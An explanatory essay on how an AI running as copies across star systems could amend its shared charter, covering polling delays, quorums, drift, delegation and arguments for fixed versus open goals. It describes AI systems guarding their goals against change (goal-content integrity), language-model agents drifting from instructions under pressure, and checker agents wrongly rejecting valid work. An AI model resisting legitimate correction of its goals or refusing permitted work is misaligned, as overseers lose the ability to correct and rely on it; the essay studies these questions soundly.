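# Amending the shared values of an AI spread across the stars when its copies cannot meet

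## The problem: copies that share goals and cannot meet

Some proposals for governing settlement beyond the Solar System rely on a single artificial intelligence that runs as many copies, each in charge of a different star system and all working from the same goals. No signal travels faster than light, so messages between the copies take years to millennia to arrive. If somebody finds a mistake in the goals, or learns something the designers did not know, it is hard for the whole system to adopt a correction because consulting every copy takes thousands of years.

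A *copy* is one running instance of the AI, in charge of one star system (its *site*) and started from the same goals as the others. The *charter* is the text or stored specification that states the shared goals and the rule for changing them. An *amendment* is a change made under that rule, and *drift* is a change that no rule authorised. What makes a change legitimate, rather than just successful, is a separate question.

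### Why anyone imagines such a system

*A nightwatchman on every probe*, a recent essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, develops a passing suggestion in the space-governance supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The essay starts from the premise that ordinary law enforcement fails at a distance. If an aggressor conquers an occupied galaxy, the inhabitants of neighbouring galaxies may need millions of years to hear of it and prepare a response. Meanwhile, one rogue star system could start a wasteful race for resources, create suffering on an astronomical scale, or perhaps, if physics allows it, trigger a catastrophe that spreads at the speed of light. Punishment afterwards is useless against such a catastrophe, so whatever prevents it must already be in that star system.

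Forethought therefore proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", named after Robert Nozick's minimal state. The nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage over everything else in the colony, enforce a short universal code, and prevent any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman on board.

The code would also need updating. Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to accept policy changes from legitimate authorities. In its example, everyone votes to add a new prohibition, and the copies in every star system then change their policy. The essay leaves open who would vote and how, though it treats both questions as important.

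Such a system is more likely to need amending because of new moral insights than because of new physics. Forethought expects science to be nearly complete before the probes leave, so that new ways of destroying the universe are unlikely to turn up later. That argument is much weaker for ethics. In the same essay, Forethought warns that a code that is too expansive and too hard to update could close off moral progress, while rogue actors could rewrite one that is too easy to update.

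Nobody can count on a bad charter losing its influence over time, either. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve a detailed specification of values perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. If they are right, a mistake in the charter could last about as long as the parts it gets right.

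Copies in different star systems would need to vote because their evidence differs. Each has watched its own colony for centuries and has heard about the others only late. If the copies and their evidence were identical, they would presumably reach the same conclusions, and one could answer for all. The voters might instead be the settlers, as in Forethought's example, but they would face the same delays.

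### Waiting or splitting

The usual protection against contradictory decisions is a *quorum*, the smallest set of copies whose agreement binds all of them. The most familiar kind is a simple majority. Any two majorities of the same electorate share at least one member. With nine copies, for example, a majority is five, and two separate groups of five would need ten copies. So if five copies have approved an amendment and five have approved its opposite, at least one copy has approved both. A rule that no copy may support two contradictory amendments is therefore enough to stop both from passing. Higher thresholds increase the overlap. Two groups that each contain two thirds of the electorate share at least a third of it.

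Any two majorities are certain to share a member only if they come from the same electorate. If the nine copies are divided into an eastern region of five and a western region of four, and each region decides by its own majority, three copies are enough to decide in either region. The two groups of three have no member in common, so the east can adopt a rule that the west has just forbidden.

Regions can decide quickly on their own, but they may adopt contradictory amendments before they hear from each other. Suppose two regions lie 2,000 light-years apart. The east amends its charter in year 0, and the west adopts a contradictory amendment in year 300. The west learns of the eastern change in year 2,000, after 1,700 years under its own amendment, and the east learns of the western change in year 2,300. This is a *split*, in which two groups of copies hold different charters and each regards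 its own as valid. A split can happen without either side breaking a rule or malfunctioning.

A 2002 proof shows that no protocol can remove the choice. In *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, Gilbert and Lynch consider a network split into two groups that cannot exchange messages. If one group records a new value and a user then asks the other group for it, that group must either fail to answer or risk giving the old value. This result, usually called the CAP theorem, concerns lost messages, whereas a message between stars is only late. But until the message arrives, the receiving side is in the same position as if nobody had sent it.

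Unlike the nodes in the worst case of that proof, copies have clocks and know the distances between them, so each can work out when a reply is overdue. Gilbert and Lynch show that a network with timers and a known maximum delay can return correct data whenever all messages arrive, and stale data only when some go missing. Between stars, a copy has to wait centuries or millennia before it can conclude that a reply is overdue.

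The copies can wait for a shared decision, or they can act now and risk a split. While they wait, they can all keep applying the old charter. How much harm this does depends on what is wrong with the charter and how long they wait.

### How long a vote takes

The wait can be calculated for a simple case in which copies are spread evenly through a ball 1,000 light-years in radius and each replies as soon as a proposal arrives. The *polling time* is the number of years from sending a proposal to receiving the last reply needed to decide it. The figures that follow come from elementary geometry, not from any author's findings.

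Suppose the copy at the centre calls the vote. A copy r light-years away receives the proposal after r years, and its reply takes another r years to come back. Because the copies fill the ball evenly, the fraction of them within distance r is (r/1,000)³. Setting this equal to f, the fraction that must answer, and solving for r gives a polling time of

2,000 × f^(1/3) years.

If the vote starts at a point on the ball's surface instead, the replies from within distance r come from a fraction r³(8 − 3r)/16 of the ball, taking the ball's radius as 1. The polling time has no tidy formula, but one can solve for r numerically and double it.

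| Share of copies that must answer | Polling time from the centre | Polling time from the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1,587 years | 2,457 years |
| Two thirds | 1,747 years | 2,834 years |
| Three quarters | 1,817 years | 3,028 years |
| All | 2,000 years | 4,000 years |

News of the result then takes up to 1,000 more years to reach the other copies from the centre, or up to 2,000 from the edge. If a majority poll is called from the centre, an amendment that must start everywhere on the same date therefore cannot take effect before about year 2,587.

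The threshold matters less than the caller's location. Raising the threshold from half of the copies to three quarters adds 230 years, or about 14 per cent, to a poll called from the centre, while moving the caller from the centre to the edge adds 870 years to a majority poll. The threshold has a smaller effect because most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. Half of the sites are more than 794 light-years from the centre, so a poll that needs half the copies must already reach most of the way to the edge, and the remaining copies are not much farther. A thousand copies and ten million copies give the same results if they are spread the same way. Doubling the radius doubles every figure in the table.

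Choosing a bare majority over a three-quarters rule therefore saves little time. Unanimity would take only 2,000 years if every copy's reply arrived, but one failed copy or lost reply can delay the count indefinitely.

These polling times are also lower bounds, because they assume no deliberation and count all answers rather than only approvals. If 60 per cent of the copies approve and the approvals are spread evenly, the caller must hear from five sixths of the electorate to collect approvals from half of it, which takes 1,882 years.

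Computer scientists face the same minimum delay on Earth, where it is a fraction of a second. *pod* (Alpos, David and colleagues, 2025), a design for shared ledgers, takes one round trip as the physical minimum for recording an entry and having others read it as confirmed. Its protocol comes close to that minimum because the machines that keep the ledger do not communicate with one another, but this also means it cannot put all entries in a single agreed order. The protocols surveyed in the paper that do guarantee such an order need four to eight one-way trips. At 1,000 years a trip, that would be 4,000 to 8,000 years, which matters if two conflicting amendments are travelling at once. *Hypothetical Problems concerning the Theory of Relativity on Cryptographic Currency Implementations* (Ladha, 2016), a short student paper, reaches a similar conclusion about a currency ledger shared between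 planets. The interval between entries has to grow with the diameter of the network, and rival versions of the ledger become more likely as the distances increase.

History offers little guidance at this scale. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together with delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message from the centre of the ball to its edge takes 4,000 times as long. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* expects trouble even at the distance of Mars, which a signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to reach. It argues that once facts can change before instructions arrive, central jurisdiction weakens and authority passes to many local centres. Both comparisons concern human institutions, whose officials die and whose successors want other things. Copies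 that hold their goals fixed might stay together for far longer, though they would still be acting on outdated information.

### An electorate that grows during the count

The fixed edge of the ball above is a convenient assumption, but probably wrong. A civilisation that has settled a thousand light-years in every direction is likely still expanding, in which case the polling time grows too.

Suppose the first probes leave the centre in year 0 and the frontier advances in all directions at a fraction b of the speed of light. In year T the centre opens a poll. The proposal travels faster than the frontier and catches up with it in year T/(1 − b), at a distance of bT/(1 − b) light-years. The reply from that point needs another bT/(1 − b) years to come home. Adding the two, the centre hears from the frontier in year

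T(1 + b)/(1 − b).

If a civilisation sends a poll from its origin at time T after launch, replies from a frontier expanding at half the speed of light arrive at 3T after launch. At nine tenths of the speed of light, they arrive at 19T, so a poll sent a thousand years after launch gets its replies from the frontier nineteen thousand years after launch.

To connect this with the fixed ball, suppose the frontier moves at half light speed and the poll opens in year 2,000, when the settled region has a radius of 1,000 light-years. The proposal reaches the frontier in year 4,000, and the frontier's answer reaches the centre in year 6,000. By then the settled region has tripled in radius and grown to 27 times its original volume. Of that final volume, 1/27 was settled when the poll opened, and another 7/27 was settled in time for answers to reach the centre by the count. The remaining 19/27 was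 settled too late, so about 70 per cent of the sites that exist at the count have had no part in it. If the centre then announces the result, the news reaches the frontier in year 12,000, when the settled volume is 216 times what it was when the poll opened.

The poll could count only the copies that existed when it opened. The figures would then be the same as for the fixed ball, with the last reply arriving in year 4,000. By that date the settled volume has grown eightfold, so the voters would be only an eighth of the copies the result would bind.

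Growth also undermines the guarantee that quorums were supposed to give, because two majorities are certain to overlap only if both come from the same electorate. Of the 27 parts settled in year 6,000, fourteen make a majority, and those fourteen need not include the original one. A later vote could therefore reverse an earlier one even though no copy took part in both. That may be acceptable if the later voters know about the earlier decision and mean to overturn it. If they have not yet heard of it, there is no shared member to expose the contradiction.

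### Where contact ends

Gravity holds the stars within a galaxy together, so a copy that waits long enough for an answer from another copy in the same galaxy will get one. Between distant galaxies, the answer may never arrive, because the space between them is expanding at an accelerating rate.

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) gives the physical limits on contact across the universe. A light signal sent from Earth today can eventually reach places that are now within 16.5 billion light-years, and about three galaxies a year pass out of that range. A vote also needs a reply, and nothing sent out today can go farther than about 8.2 billion light-years and still get a reply back to Earth. In about 150 billion years, even neighbouring groups of galaxies will have lost contact with one another. The Milky Way will then be in contact only with the rest of its Local Group, a set of 55 galaxies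 held together by gravity.

A civilisation that expands across these distances can lose touch with its settlements from the day it founds them. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) treats the reachable distance as a fixed total, which the outward journey and each signal between colony and home use up. If the civilisation expands at a fraction v of light speed, the share of its final volume that can exchange at least n successive signals with the home galaxy is 1/(1 + vn)³. Above about 0.26 of light speed, settlements in most of the final volume can never signal home, and the share of the volume cut off in this way approaches seven eighths as the expansion nears light speed.

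To take part in a vote, a colony needs at least two signals, one to send its answer and one to hear the result. With n = 2 and half light speed, Olson's formula leaves one eighth of the final volume within reach of a vote. A civilisation that wanted to keep every site within reach would have to stop expanding well before it came to the physical limit.

Even copies that remain in contact can hold only a finite number of votes. Olson estimates that the Milky Way could exchange about 2,770 successive signals with NGC 300, a large galaxy just outside the Local Group, and about 70 with the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away. If each vote takes a proposal and a reply, and each result travels with the next proposal, copies in the Milky Way and Perseus–Pisces could hold about 35 votes in the whole future of the universe.

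All of these figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating indefinitely. Ord notes that the evidence does not yet exclude some rival models, and that the limits might not apply without accelerating expansion. If the standard model holds, every group of galaxies will eventually be cut off from the others and have to decide on amendments alone. Ord thinks a civilisation would have to keep its outposts' goals in harmony and set them on a good course before then. A site that has passed out of reach keeps the last charter it received, and can change it only as far as that charter allows an isolated copy to. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off at that stage, since a disaster in one isolated galaxy could no longer spread to the next, but concedes that this would not prevent suffering within each galaxy.

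## What separates a legitimate amendment from drift

Suppose the charter requires every copy to prevent astronomical suffering in its star system, an aim in Forethought's universal code. A copy could change its conduct under that clause in three ways.

A copy whose values include a clause protecting digital minds from suffering could adopt a new means to the same goal. For example, if it has been inspecting large computing centres for simulated minds in pain and learns that much smaller machines can run such minds, it could start inspecting those too. It could also adopt a new reading of the goal. If evidence persuades it that very simple digital minds can suffer, it could extend its protection to them without changing the clause's wording. Or it could adopt a new goal. It might conclude that killing a mind painlessly is also wrong, and forbid that even though it involves no suffering.

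A copy can adopt new means without permission, because the charter already requires it to do whatever prevents suffering, but a new goal requires an amendment. New interpretations of the charter are harder to classify. Extending protection to simple digital minds looks like a sensible application of the clause on suffering. But a copy that came to count every frustrated wish as suffering would run its colony very differently, so two copies can drift apart even while their charters remain identical.

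Finnveden and colleagues give three signs that an AI has drifted rather than reacted properly to new information. Its new aims may plainly contradict the stored wording. An earlier version of the same AI, given a short and faithful summary of the new view, may be confident that the view breaks a rule that was never meant to be broken. Or the AI's conclusion may depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. An institution could test for this by starting many fresh copies of the original AI, briefing each one differently, and comparing their answers.

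A site can run these checks without signaling any other star. But an earlier version may also reject a real moral advance. Tomasik remarks in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* that medieval European peasants might be horrified by modern gender equality and religious indifference. If they were the earlier version, they would report drift. The checks also cannot keep sites in agreement. If one site has met simple digital minds and another has not, both can pass every check and still interpret the shared values differently.

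### Drift in present-day agents

Researchers already measure goal drift in language-model agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by choosing one action after another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define it as a tendency to deviate from a neutral baseline when an agent meets competing goals, or after it has pursued another goal as a step towards its own. Every agent they tested drifted more when it had to adapt over a long period under adversarial pressure, though some kept to their goals much better than others. Agents seem to drift partly because they become more prone to matching patterns in the preceding text as it gets longer. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on the same code, also finds that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals.

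In such tests the model stays the same while its behaviour drifts from the original instruction. So even if digital error correction preserved a charter perfectly, a copy's conduct could still depart from it. The tests are weak evidence about how a far more capable system would behave over centuries.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that check other agents' work and reject results that already meet the group's goal, because they give too much weight to their own task of accepting only what is beyond doubt. A copy assigned to guard the charter against drift might reject legitimate amendments for the same reason.

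### The argument against any amendment

The case for allowing no amendments rests on three premises. An agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. By those goals, a change of final goals usually looks like a loss. Every channel through which goals can change also lets in mistakes and hostile influence. If all three hold, copies that care about the charter's present aims should want a charter that nobody can amend.

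Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, expects advanced AIs to tend to protect their present goals. His example is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist altered its goals so that it enjoyed burning them, its future self would destroy what it now wants to keep, so it has a strong reason to guard its goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this *goal-content integrity*. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom restricts the argument to final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake. It will routinely change its subgoals as it learns.

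It is hard to see what standard a single agent that plans ahead could use to judge a change, other than the goals it has now. But Omohundro's drives are tendencies that appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them, so builders could try to make copies that accept changes from a specified authority. Tomasik also doubts that advanced AI will always have one crisp set of goals. It may be a society of interacting parts, with no single set of current goals to judge by. A stored charter reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a copy that runs a whole star system may contain many parts that interpret the charter for themselves.

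Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions to the premise that an agent sees a change to its final goals as a loss. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes an agent that deters attacks by giving itself a desire to retaliate, even when retaliating harms it, and revealing that desire to others. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that partners will trust it, or might already want to become an agent motivated by compassion. Both also mention an agent that deletes part of its goals to save storage. The exception for promises could matter here, because a copy that wants to trade with another star system over millennia may need to make its commitments credible.

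A much larger exception covers goals that refer to something outside themselves, such as people's wishes. One goal that Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could preserve is to always do what some particular group of humans would have wanted. Suppose a charter tells the copies to do what people would want on reflection, and includes a list of prohibitions as the founders' best guess at what that is. If a copy learns that people would, on reflection, have wanted a different list, keeping the old one defeats the copy's own goal. The copy has discovered more about what its goal requires, and changing the list is a gain by its present standards.

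Telling each copy to follow people's considered wishes leaves only part of the charter open to change. The instruction itself stays fixed, and so do the founders' choices about which people count and what reflection involves. A mistake in those choices is especially hard to correct, because a copy will judge the proposed correction by the mistaken definition. Copies that work out people's wishes separately may also reach different answers.

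As for the danger of leaving a channel open, Tomasik quotes an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about an AI that modifies itself a billion times without proving each change correct. Each modification carries its own chance of failure, so the AI is practically certain to go wrong eventually. Votes accumulate risk in the same way. If a hostile group has a probability p of capturing any one vote, independently of the others, the probability that it captures at least one of n votes is

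1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose the copies vote once every 4,000 years, which is how long it takes to poll every copy in the 1,000-light-year ball from its edge. They would vote 250 times in a million years and 2,500 times in ten million. The risks per vote below are invented for illustration.

| Risk of capture in each vote | Risk over a million years | Risk over ten million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 92% |
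| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.25% | 2.5% |

Capture would probably be permanent, since whoever rewrote the charter could abolish the voting rule next.

A closed charter carries a different risk, because the founders may have made a serious mistake, with probability q. If voters would always find the mistake and repair it promptly, and capture would do no more harm than the mistake, amendment is worth allowing when q is larger than the total risk of capture. Both assumptions favour amendment. With q at 20 per cent, a capture risk of 1 in 1,000 per vote makes amendment slightly worse than closure over a million years, while a risk of 1 in 10,000 makes it much better. Over ten million years, even the smaller risk adds up to 22 per cent, which makes amendment slightly worse than closure.

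So the premise about channels is true, but how much it supports closure depends on how secure each vote is and how long the charter has to last. Timing also matters, because the founders' mistakes will probably come to light early, whereas the risk of capture returns with every vote. That favours a charter that is fairly easy to amend at first and harder to amend later. Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar path, in which an institution first secures a few decades of stability, then a few centuries, as the people in charge become more confident about their values.

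Banning formal amendments also doesn't prevent new interpretations. A copy under an unamendable charter still has to decide whether simple digital minds can suffer. It may even be more tempted to reinterpret an outdated clause if it has no lawful way to change it.

### The case for fixed goals

Some goals may be worth making permanent. Finnveden and colleagues mainly argue that lasting institutions are feasible, but they also give reasons people might want them. People might wish to enshrine basic human rights, or to prevent catastrophes that many groups would agree must never happen, such as the use of a weapon that could bring down civilisation. And unless something stays fixed, nobody can rule out bad values being locked in later.

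Permanence could also help rivals reach a compromise. Groups that distrust each other could jointly design AI systems that embody their agreement and give them the power to enforce it. An easy amendment rule would weaken such a bargain, because a minority that gave up territory for a lasting guarantee would lose both if the majority repealed the guarantee a thousand years later.

Finnveden and colleagues are confident in their arguments about preserving information and resisting disruption, but less sure that AI systems can be given the right goals and kept from drifting. They know of no argument that rules out every source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with alien civilisations. In their view, distance doesn't prevent this, because settlements whose values are stable can each keep the original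 values without contact.

The strictest design would send an identical copy with every settlement mission and make its values practically unalterable, even in response to new evidence. The copies could still learn about threats and coordinate their defence without changing their aims. The time needed for a poll would no longer matter, because nobody would hold one. Nor would a copy abandon its duties because of a persuasive argument or a forged message from another star. But any mistake in the founding values would be permanent at every site. If new evidence also could not change how a copy interprets the clauses, a copy that meets simple digital minds would have to judge their capacity to suffer by what the founders happened to believe.

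Finnveden and colleagues consider it plausibly good for an institution to resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This milder arrangement would rely on some of the same techniques as a fully closed institution. An amendable charter also needs a good deal of stability, because the copies have to preserve the amending rule and reject every change that does not come through it.

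### The case for leaving goals open

Tomasik thinks it would be very surprising if, out of all the life that has existed on Earth, twenty-first-century humans were the ones whose values lasted for billions of years. He forecasts a great deal of drift before anyone manages to preserve goals, if anyone ever does. His forecast also gives founders a reason to doubt their own values, because most past generations held some moral views that their descendants found appalling, and a generation that launches probes has no obvious claim to be the exception.

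Even founders who made no mistakes might lack the right to bind everyone who came after them. In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson starts from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take its produce but do not own it outright. He argues that their right lasts only for their own lifetime, so they cannot burden their successors with debts or laws. Using the mortality tables of the French naturalist Buffon, he calculates that half of the adults alive at any moment will be dead in 18 years and 8 months. After about 19 years, most of the people who could have agreed to a constitution are gone. Jefferson concludes that every constitution and every law expires then, and that to enforce it longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

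He also answers the objection that later generations are free to repeal whatever they dislike. Repeal would be an adequate substitute for automatic expiry only if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. But the people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery obstruct repeal, so a law that lapses is easier to manage than one that somebody has to repeal.

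This point is much stronger between stars. A majority poll called from the centre of the 1,000-light-year ball takes 1,587 years, which is more than 80 of Jefferson's 19-year terms. His 19-year figure does not carry over, since copies need not die and settlers may live for a very long time. But newcomers can outnumber the people who agreed to a charter even if nobody dies. If the frontier advances at half the speed of light, the settled volume doubles between year 2,000 and about year 2,520. Assuming that population grows in proportion to volume, those who accepted the charter in year 2,000 would then be half the population. If Jefferson's rule were adapted so that a charter lapsed once those who accepted it were no longer a majority, the charter would lapse long before a poll to renew it could finish.

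Madison objected in his reply of 4 February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that regular revision would breed factions. A government that needs renewal by a fixed date also risks an interregnum, a period with no valid government at all. For copies in different star systems, an interregnum could last for millennia if the old charter expired while its replacement was still in transit. Each copy would still have overwhelming power over its colony but no valid instructions for using it.

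Madison disputes the principle as well. He argues that the living may fairly owe something for the improvements the dead have left them, and that some debts, such as those incurred to repel a conquest, also benefit people not yet born. He requires that the burdens passed on not exceed the benefits. Someone born in a habitable settlement built by the founders' probe has received a large benefit of this kind, so the founders can reasonably attach some terms to it. It is harder to argue that a benefit received once justifies the same terms for a million years.

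Madison's remaining argument is that if only express consent counted, majority decisions would not bind anyone born into a society, and all its members would have to agree again whenever a new one came of age. He therefore accepts *tacit assent*, which he infers where nobody positively objects. Tacit assent can support the original charter, which every settlement knows from the start, but not an amendment that has yet to arrive. News of a vote counted at one edge of the ball takes 2,000 years to reach the opposite edge, and until then the sites there cannot object because they have not heard of it.

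Madison's warning about an interregnum is a good reason to keep the old charter in force until a valid replacement arrives. But Jefferson's point about repeal still applies. If a charter with no expiry date is to bind later generations, they need a way to change it that works in practice.

### Forethought's nightwatchmen

Forethought's proposal, published on 26 August 2026, tries to fix as little as possible. It would put a nightwatchman on every probe that could win a race for territory or cause a galactic catastrophe. The nightwatchman would have to be there from the start, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower one that arrived later. Forethought suggests delaying departure until people have reflected on the rules and technology is close to its final state. The nightwatchman would monitor industry and any new superintelligence in its colony, audit the use of computing power,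 and stop probes that broke the rules against wasteful racing. It could also enforce contracts between star systems and perhaps collect taxes for public goods. The inhabitants would govern themselves in other matters.

The proposal's other example of an update, besides a vote for a new prohibition, is the discovery of a new way to destroy the universe. All the nightwatchmen receive the information and watch for it. Only the vote adds a new goal. The discovery helps a nightwatchman do what the code already demands, so evidence that the danger is real matters more than the authority of whoever reports it. A nightwatchman could check the theory for itself, although it could not safely run the experiment. It would need to check carefully, since a false warning might lead it to suppress something harmless.

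Forethought expects such discoveries to be rare once the probes have left, so most of the remaining updates need a legitimate authority. The proposal does not name one, but it refers to the *AI 2040* supplement for a discussion of possible market and democratic mechanisms.

This gap is more serious than it would be in a human constitution, where citizens can refuse to obey an amendment they consider fraudulent. A colony cannot refuse a nightwatchman that has a decisive strategic advantage. Updates can also fail by accident. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be well below one. With ten billion nightwatchmen, an update that went wrong at one site in a billion would cause ten failures.

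Updating the code can also conflict with keeping it narrow. Forethought would probably oppose its own scheme without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only a short universal code. But a nightwatchman that accepts any prohibition adopted by vote has no such limit. The guarantees would have to cover which kinds of amendment a vote may make, as well as the code in force at departure.

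### Who has standing

Four groups have some claim to decide on an amendment: the founders, the copies, the inhabitants, and the settlers still to come.

The founders who wrote the charter and built the probes might still be consulted after their deaths. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could store human minds as emulations, which are detailed digital reproductions of a brain, and start them afresh to judge difficult cases. Every site could carry the same panel of founders and consult it without delay. This would help keep readings of the charter consistent, but it would give the dead the power that Jefferson wanted to deny them. A panel that restarts from the same state each time is also likely to repeat its mistakes.

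Copies know the conditions in their own star systems better than anyone elsewhere does, so they are probably more useful as witnesses, reporting what they have seen and what they expect an amendment to do, than as voters. Their votes add information only where their evidence differs, and a site that wanted more influence could run more copies. This assessment would change if the copies had interests that mattered morally, a possibility that Finnveden and colleagues raise about AI systems in general.

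The inhabitants live under the charter and suffer from its mistakes, so they seem to have the best claim to decide on new goals. But counting them is difficult, because a settlement of digital people could multiply its votes by copying its citizens. Giving each site one vote would prevent this, but would give a tiny outpost the same weight as a crowded system. A majority of inhabitants also can't be trusted with every clause. The minds who most need the ban on suffering may be ones that a colony has created and denied a vote, which is one reason to make some clauses harder to change than others.

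Settlers born after an amendment cannot vote on it, and in an expanding civilisation they soon outnumber those who could. Somebody who emigrates knowing the charter has arguably accepted it, but that person's children have not. An amending rule can therefore offer later settlers at most a realistic chance to reopen earlier decisions.

### Four tests

An amendment can follow the charter's amendment rule and still be illegitimate, because the rule may be a bad one. Four questions help to judge a rule.

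1. Who had a say? The people whom an amendment binds should have taken part in the decision, or at least have had some influence over who made it.
2. Could they know the facts? Voters need evidence about the problem and about conditions at other sites, and evidence from other sites is always old.
3. Can each site verify the result? A copy that receives an amendment should be able to confirm from the message itself, without waiting millennia for an answer to a question, that the change passed under the rule.
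4. Do all sites end with one text? They should finish with the same charter, and read it in roughly the same way.

Doing well on all four is hard. Suppose a site at the edge of the ball proposes the ban on painless killing and puts it to every inhabited system. When the proposal reaches the opposite edge, the evidence behind it is 2,000 years old. The last ballots return in year 4,000, and the result reaches the opposite edge in year 6,000. Everyone alive when the proposal reached them had a say, but those born later are bound by a vote they missed. A distant site could check the signatures on the ballots but could not rule out a rival amendment on its way from somewhere else. A small council near the centre could decide much sooner, use fresher local evidence and be less likely to make conflicting decisions, but hardly anyone would have a say.

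A developer on Earth has an easier task. Anthropic, for example, writes and publishes a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. When it revises the text, it can consult recent evidence, train new models on the new version and retire the old models, and it can always say which version is current. People can still dispute whether the right people had a say, since the company makes the decision. Copies in different star systems have no such central authority unless their charter creates one by letting a single copy or region decide for the rest.

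## Delegated authority: letting one copy or region decide

A charter can name a *delegate*, a copy or body that may amend or interpret the charter without waiting for the others to vote. Suppose it allows the copy at one site on the edge of the 1,000-light-year ball to revise the clauses on digital minds (the delegation's *scope*) for 500 years (its *duration*). The delegate must send every change, with its reasons, to the centre at once (the *duty to report*). A change lapses unless the centre later confirms it (*ratification*), and the centre may withdraw the delegate's powers early (*recall*).

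Limits on scope and duration work at any distance, because the delegate can read them in its charter and count the years on its own clock. The other conditions, such as recall and ratification, depend on messages. If the centre is 1,000 light-years away, it learns of a change 1,000 years after the delegate makes it, and its answer takes another 1,000 years to arrive. If a delegate with a 500-year term abuses its powers on its first day, the recall arrives 1,500 years after the term ends. When a term is shorter than the round trip, recall comes too late to remove the delegate, and ratification can only settle whether to keep or undo what the delegate did.

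### A single seat, regional delegates and envoys

A charter could let a *single seat*, one copy whose decisions bind all the others, make amendments. From the centre of the ball, the seat can announce in year 0 that an amendment takes effect everywhere in year 1,000, when the news reaches the edge. An amendment decided by a majority poll called from the same place could not take effect everywhere until about year 2,587. All the copies also keep the same text, but that text now amounts to an instruction to follow the seat. If the seat's goals drift, its amendments are still valid under the charter, and every other copy carries them out.

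Each regional delegate amends the charter for its own region. A delegate in the middle of a region 100 light-years in radius can consult every site in it within 200 years. The ball has the volume of a thousand such regions, so it could end up with a thousand lawful charters. The only goals that every copy shares would then be those in the clauses that no region may change. Borders also become a problem, since one region may protect a kind of digital mind that its neighbour lets people delete.

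The third arrangement uses travelling envoys with full powers, like the ambassadors who once negotiated treaties without being able to consult their governments. Because the AI is software, an envoy can travel as a signal, provided that its destination has machines ready to run it. If two regions 2,000 light-years apart negotiate an amendment by message, an offer, a counter-offer and an acceptance take 6,000 years. If each region instead sends an envoy to a site halfway between them, the envoys meet after 1,000 years, bargain for as many rounds as they like, and send the result home in another 1,000, so both regions have the same text after 2,000 years. However, each region is then bound by the decision of a copy that left home 2,000 years earlier, with instructions from that time.

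### When a distant principal should delegate

In economics, delegation involves a *principal*, who wants something done, and an *agent*, who does it and may want something slightly different. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss who knows too little about a subordinate's proposal approves it for fear of picking something worse, which gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority.

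In their model, a principal and an agent consider several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The agent learns what the projects are worth with probability e, and the principal does so with probability E. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is at most 1 and measures how well their aims agree. If the principal keeps the right to decide, she can expect

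E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B,

minus the cost of her investigation. Either she is informed and chooses her favourite, or she is uninformed and approves what an informed agent proposes. If she gives the right away, an informed agent picks its own favourite, and her advice counts only when the agent has learned nothing. She can then expect e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B, minus the same cost. Holding both probabilities fixed and subtracting, the formal right is worth

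e·E·(1 − α)·B

to her. It matters only when both sides are informed and they disagree. Distance makes E small for any decision that cannot wait, and copies that started from the same goals should have α close to 1. With invented values of 0.9 for e, 0.1 for E and 0.95 for α, the right to decide is worth less than half of one per cent of B. A distant copy will therefore have real authority over urgent matters whatever the charter provides.

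Aghion and Tirole add that an agent investigates harder when nobody can overrule it. This benefit is probably smaller for copies, which should want the facts for the charter's sake anyway.

A principal could also ask the agent for a report and then decide for herself, but an agent with different aims has a reason to slant its report. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that the principal does better to delegate as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to her uncertainty about the environment. The case for delegation is stronger between stars, because even an honest report is old when it arrives. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This counts against a charter that requires the centre to ratify every change before it takes effect.

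Regional delegates must also coordinate their decisions. In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) model a firm whose divisions must adapt to local conditions and coordinate with each other. They show that leaving decisions to the divisions can be better than having headquarters decide, even when coordination matters a great deal, because managers who need each other's cooperation have less reason to exaggerate when they talk. They cite General Motors, where Alfred Sloan set up a committee in 1923 so that engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas while the division managers kept their powers.

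That result depends on the managers talking before they decide. Two regional delegates 200 light-years apart can also talk first if the amendment can wait several centuries. If it is more urgent, each has to act without knowing what the other has done.

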